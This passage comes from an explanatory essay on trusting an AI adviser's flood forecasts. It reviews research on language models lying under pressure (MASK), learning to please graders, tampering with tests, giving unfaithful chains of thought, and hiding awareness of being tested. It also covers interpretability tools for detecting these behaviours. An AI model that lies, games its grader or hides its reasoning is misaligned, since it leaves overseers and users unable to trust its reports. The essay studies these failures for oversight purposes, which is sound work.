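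Developers can also change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures in which the forecaster makes a forecast, developers record how people respond, and the forecaster adjusts to those results as if its next forecast would not change them. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to an accurate, performatively stable forecast. There can be more than one such forecast, and which one the forecaster reaches depends on details such as the starting point. If training began near 5%, the forecaster might settle on the forecast that discourages the campaigners, but it wouldn't have chosen that forecast to improve its score.

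### What a disinterested predictor avoids

A predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI should have no incentive to lie about the new motor or to talk down the tax, because its developers never reward it for the results of its released answers. Hudson lists several ways a system might still learn to influence outcomes, including competition between forecasters. Bengio's rule forbids developers from keeping whichever version made the most accurate released forecasts, but customers can still do the same. If every city hires the adviser with the best track record, advisers that make their own forecasts come true will win more business.

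A predictor with no stake in the outcome is still subject to the optimizer's curse. An exact posterior would already include Smith and Winkler's correction, so the design with the highest posterior value would, on average, perform as well as predicted, provided the prior was right. But a trained network only approximates the posterior. Suppose it badly overrates one design in 3,000. That error rate would look excellent in a test of randomly chosen designs, but a search through all 3,000 for the best design would probably pick the overrated one.

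The predictor would also have no records of barriers that nobody built. Two different announcements about the tax could still both be accurate. The predictor's indifference is an advantage in the tax case, because the council can ask how the vote would go if it published 5% or 50%, and then decide for itself which forecast to release.

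## Whether a system's statements match its beliefs

A predictor of the kind Bengio wants would put its own forecast in the report. The city is more likely to use a language model trained to give highly rated answers. Such a model might write something it doesn't believe, even if it forecasts well.

### Honesty under pressure

Many tests of AI honesty actually measure accuracy. They count correct answers to factual questions, so a model can score better by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, using about 1,500 situations that each involve a fact people can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask a model about the fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they give the model a reason to state something else, for instance by asking for a press statement that would read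 better with a different number. They count the model's response as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the belief is wrong, but not if the model dodges the question.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure, including asking a model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood and asking it to stand by something false it said earlier.

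Lie rates for the best-known models ranged from 27% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2, and none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computation used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These models are now old, so their lie rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The correlations are more useful because they show that developers can make a model much more accurate without making it more honest.

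A second language model did the marking and agreed with human markers on 86% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. In many of the situations, the model being tested also lied to outsiders on behalf of the person instructing it, so a council that instructs its own AI adviser is safer than one reading a report written by a contractor's AI.

The bigger limitation is that Ren and colleagues have to treat the neutral answer as the belief. A human simulator, which always reports what an engineer would believe instead of what it believes itself, would give the same answer with and without pressure, and so would pass. The comparison still works for forecasts that nobody can check, because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. The council could ask for the eighty-year probability in neutral terms, then have someone ask again while posing as a builder about to lose the contract.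 If the adviser says 60% the first time and 95% the second, at least one answer doesn't match its belief.

### What models learn about their graders

Developers often train models by having an automated *grader* score each attempt at a task. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Developers can't easily tell which it has learned, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

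Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, planted beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, much as Slocum and colleagues did. One copy of a model learned that its grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. Writing *R* for how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

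$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants single}) - R(\text{leadership wants single})$$

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and positive for one that follows the grader. Stating two opposed preferences is essential because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The team tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gaps changed much less when the documents instead set users, leadership and EU law against one another.

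After punctuation, the researchers studied honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task then turns out to require that tool. The table shows how often two of the versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
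| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was *more* honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would score well. This makes the eighty-year forecast harder to trust, because no grader can compare it with the outcome. In 2020 Christiano described a system that gives whichever answer will score best as a theoretical possibility. The o3 results show a model moving towards something similar during training.

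The evidence doesn't show that the model would misreport a forecast, because nobody tested that. It comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Released models also go through safety training that these versions lacked. The method correctly identified models that the team had trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models may notice that someone has planted a belief.

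Flawed grading seems to make the problem worse. The team tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. When it chose between two ways of writing lists, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. A grader that rewards long-range forecasts for looking convincing is flawed in a similar way.

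Christiano now thinks that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly lie to get them, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which introduces his 2026 lectures. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If that text showed what led to the answer, the council could read it to check whether the forecast was based on ground surveys or on what people wanted to hear.

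In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

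Other tests look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still produced some of these false justifications. Researchers can also tamper with a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into a crucial step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

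Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a professor's hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. But forecasting a flood takes many steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some down, where engineers can check them.

That protection weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models do. He also cites OpenAI's finding that a monitor can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The o3 experiments show a hint of the same gap. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at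 it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such actions without any discussion of the grader.

The council would usually see even less than this, because it would read only the finished report. *Lie to Me* cites work suggesting that a model's private reasoning may reflect its reasons better than the text it shows to users, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ.

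A city that controls its adviser can partly address this problem by repeating the Anthropic experiment. It could request the report once with a note that the mayor prefers a wall, and once without. If the recommendation changes with the note over many such pairs, the note influenced it, regardless of the reasoning the adviser gives. But the city can only run this test if it already suspects that the mayor's preference has an influence.

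### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model can give a wrong answer while the right one is still available inside it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence saying the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. They traced the fall to an internal signal connected with refusing requests, which made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Suppressing that signal brought accuracy back to 93%. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would have scored zero rather than 48%, so a false statement need not come from anything like a plan to deceive.

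The simplest tool for finding such hidden knowledge is a *linear probe*. While a model processes text, its state at each point is a long list of numbers, called activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains probes using an imaginary AI with three neurons. A researcher makes it think about cats in many contexts, averages the activations, and gets something like 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and new activations that point strongly in it suggest that the AI is thinking about cats. To build a truth probe, researchers do the same with statements they know to be true or false. The probe then turns the activations *h* into a probability:

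$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the researchers choose the direction *w* and the offset *b* to fit the labelled statements.

The city's engineers can label statements about gates they have inspected, but not statements about the 2070s. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They took pairs of opposite statements, such as "the gate is sealed" and "the gate is not sealed", and searched for a direction that minimised

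$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the statement and its opposite. The first term is zero when they add up to 100%, and the second penalizes giving 50% to everything. A probe that tracks truth satisfies both conditions, but so does one that tracks whether an engineer would believe the statement, so the formula can't be used to distinguish them.

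According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies using large maps of a model's internal concepts generally did no better than simpler techniques such as probes. Some evidence also suggests that probes can find things that affect behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model internally distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. However, a probe can detect only what its builders chose to look for.

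### Translating activity into text

Newer tools produce a description in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn a set of activations into a paragraph of text, and the other to rebuild the activations from the paragraph alone. Both earn more reward when the rebuilt numbers, *ĥ*, are close to the originals, *h*. The usual measure of success is the share of the variation between activations that survives the round trip:

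$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, and points out that it compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text is true.

The two copies could in principle pass information in a code that only looks like English. Researchers discourage this by starting training on another model's guesses about what the activations mean. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those guesses matter by replacing them with implausible ones. The resulting tool rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is right.

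An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An engineer could ask, "Does this model believe the gate is sealed?" But the oracle may recover the text that the model was reading and answer from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, and that existing ones also tend to give vague or made-up answers. An oracle may also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with such blind spots for particular concepts.

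The Jacobian lens, a more modest tool, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, without composing sentences about them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly by discarding parts of the data that gave poor readings.

### Testing a translation when nobody knows the belief

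To measure how often these tools are wrong, researchers need cases where they know what the model believes. They usually create these cases, for example by training a model to keep a secret word and checking whether a tool finds it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this test to compare ways of estimating how confident an oracle should be. The best method was to list the possible answers beforehand and have the oracle score each one. A city can list "sealed" and "not sealed" as possible answers, but it can't list a hazard that nobody has thought of.

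Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried tests closer to an auditor's work on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book, or the age of a blogger. It nearly always did better when it read English descriptions of its activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that it had but didn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at these questions from the text alone, which leaves less hidden knowledge for such descriptions to reveal. The researchers also broke a tool that the small model needed for office tasks, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that it represented the result as fake, though scores on this test varied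 widely between training runs.

The descriptions were less helpful in explaining why the model made an error. When the researchers misled it with a hint, longer training and better designs didn't make the descriptions better at showing whether the hint had caused the error. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

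*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports full audits in which AI investigators looked for the hidden flaw in a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators equipped with these descriptions found the flaw in 12–15% of attempts, four to five times as often as those without them, but still missed it at least 85% of the time.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that descriptions of a model's activations make false claims about the text the model has read, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details, though a different training signal slowed the growth of those details. A description can also identify a set of activations without describing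 it well, just as people can find a house from a description that gets the colour of the door wrong, and the wrong detail may be an important one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier tool whose descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 96% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward statements it could verify and penalise those it could refute. When they did this for too long, the descriptions became vague. Their method also checks claims about the text, which anyone can read, and relies on the improvement carrying over to claims about beliefs, which nobody can read. The city first faced this problem of transfer with its adviser, and now faces it with the tool that reads the adviser.

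Developers use these tools despite their errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied theirs in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Such a tool can be useful without being good enough to rely on alone. Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, ten of them insincere, and a tool flags 90% of the insincere statements and 5% of the sincere ones. It will flag nine insincere statements and about 50 sincere ones. Engineers could reasonably investigate all 59, but a council that rejected every report with a flag would reject almost every report of this length.

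### What a truthful report can leave out

None of this protects the council from a report that leaves out something important, even if every sentence in it is sincere and true. MASK deliberately counts only false statements, not omissions, so it would not catch an adviser that never mentions in its report that its design would flood the farms next door.

Selective reporting can also distort a forecast. Suppose the adviser has read ten independent studies of the ice sheet. Five favour the low-sea model and five the high-sea model, each by a factor of two, so together they leave even odds unchanged. If the report accurately describes only the five reassuring studies, a council that takes the list as complete will raise its probability for the low-sea model from 50% to

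$$\frac{2^5}{2^5+1} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 97\%$$

The council's estimate of the chance of eighty dry years then rises from 69% to about 96%, even though the adviser has said nothing false. If the council knows that ten studies exist, it can protect itself by asking about the other five. It could also set the rules for which studies to include before the adviser starts reading them.

Honesty tests can cover an omission once someone asks directly about the omitted fact. If the design would flood someone else and the council asks about that, the adviser has to admit it, dodge or lie. This works only for questions that somebody thinks of. The council can ask more generally which fact would be most likely to change its decision, but it can't easily tell whether the answer is right.

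Developers have started to measure part of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tests of whether GPT-6.2 models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from finishing a task. The testers create the obstacle, so they know what a complete report would contain. A city could similarly give its adviser the original documents from old projects whose drawbacks are now well known, and count how many of those drawbacks appear in the adviser's reports.

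A model may recognise such a test and behave differently. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Those that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. So the tests can help a city choose between advisers, but they are less reliable for predicting how often the chosen adviser will leave something out.

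Tools that read activations could help if the adviser thought about the farms but didn't mention them. Describing the activations behind every word of a long report takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging over stretches of text. This helped reveal invented results, which the model represented throughout the made-up passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's answer. A brief thought about the farms would be easy to miss in the same way. Even if a tool found one, it would show only that the adviser had considered the farms, not whether it expected the council to care.

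The adviser may also never have thought about the farms. A report on a design with a million components has to leave out nearly everything, and the adviser can choose the right details to include only if it knows what matters to the council. If nobody told it that the city cares about its neighbours, it could leave the farms out in good faith, and a test that compares its statements with its beliefs would show no mismatch.
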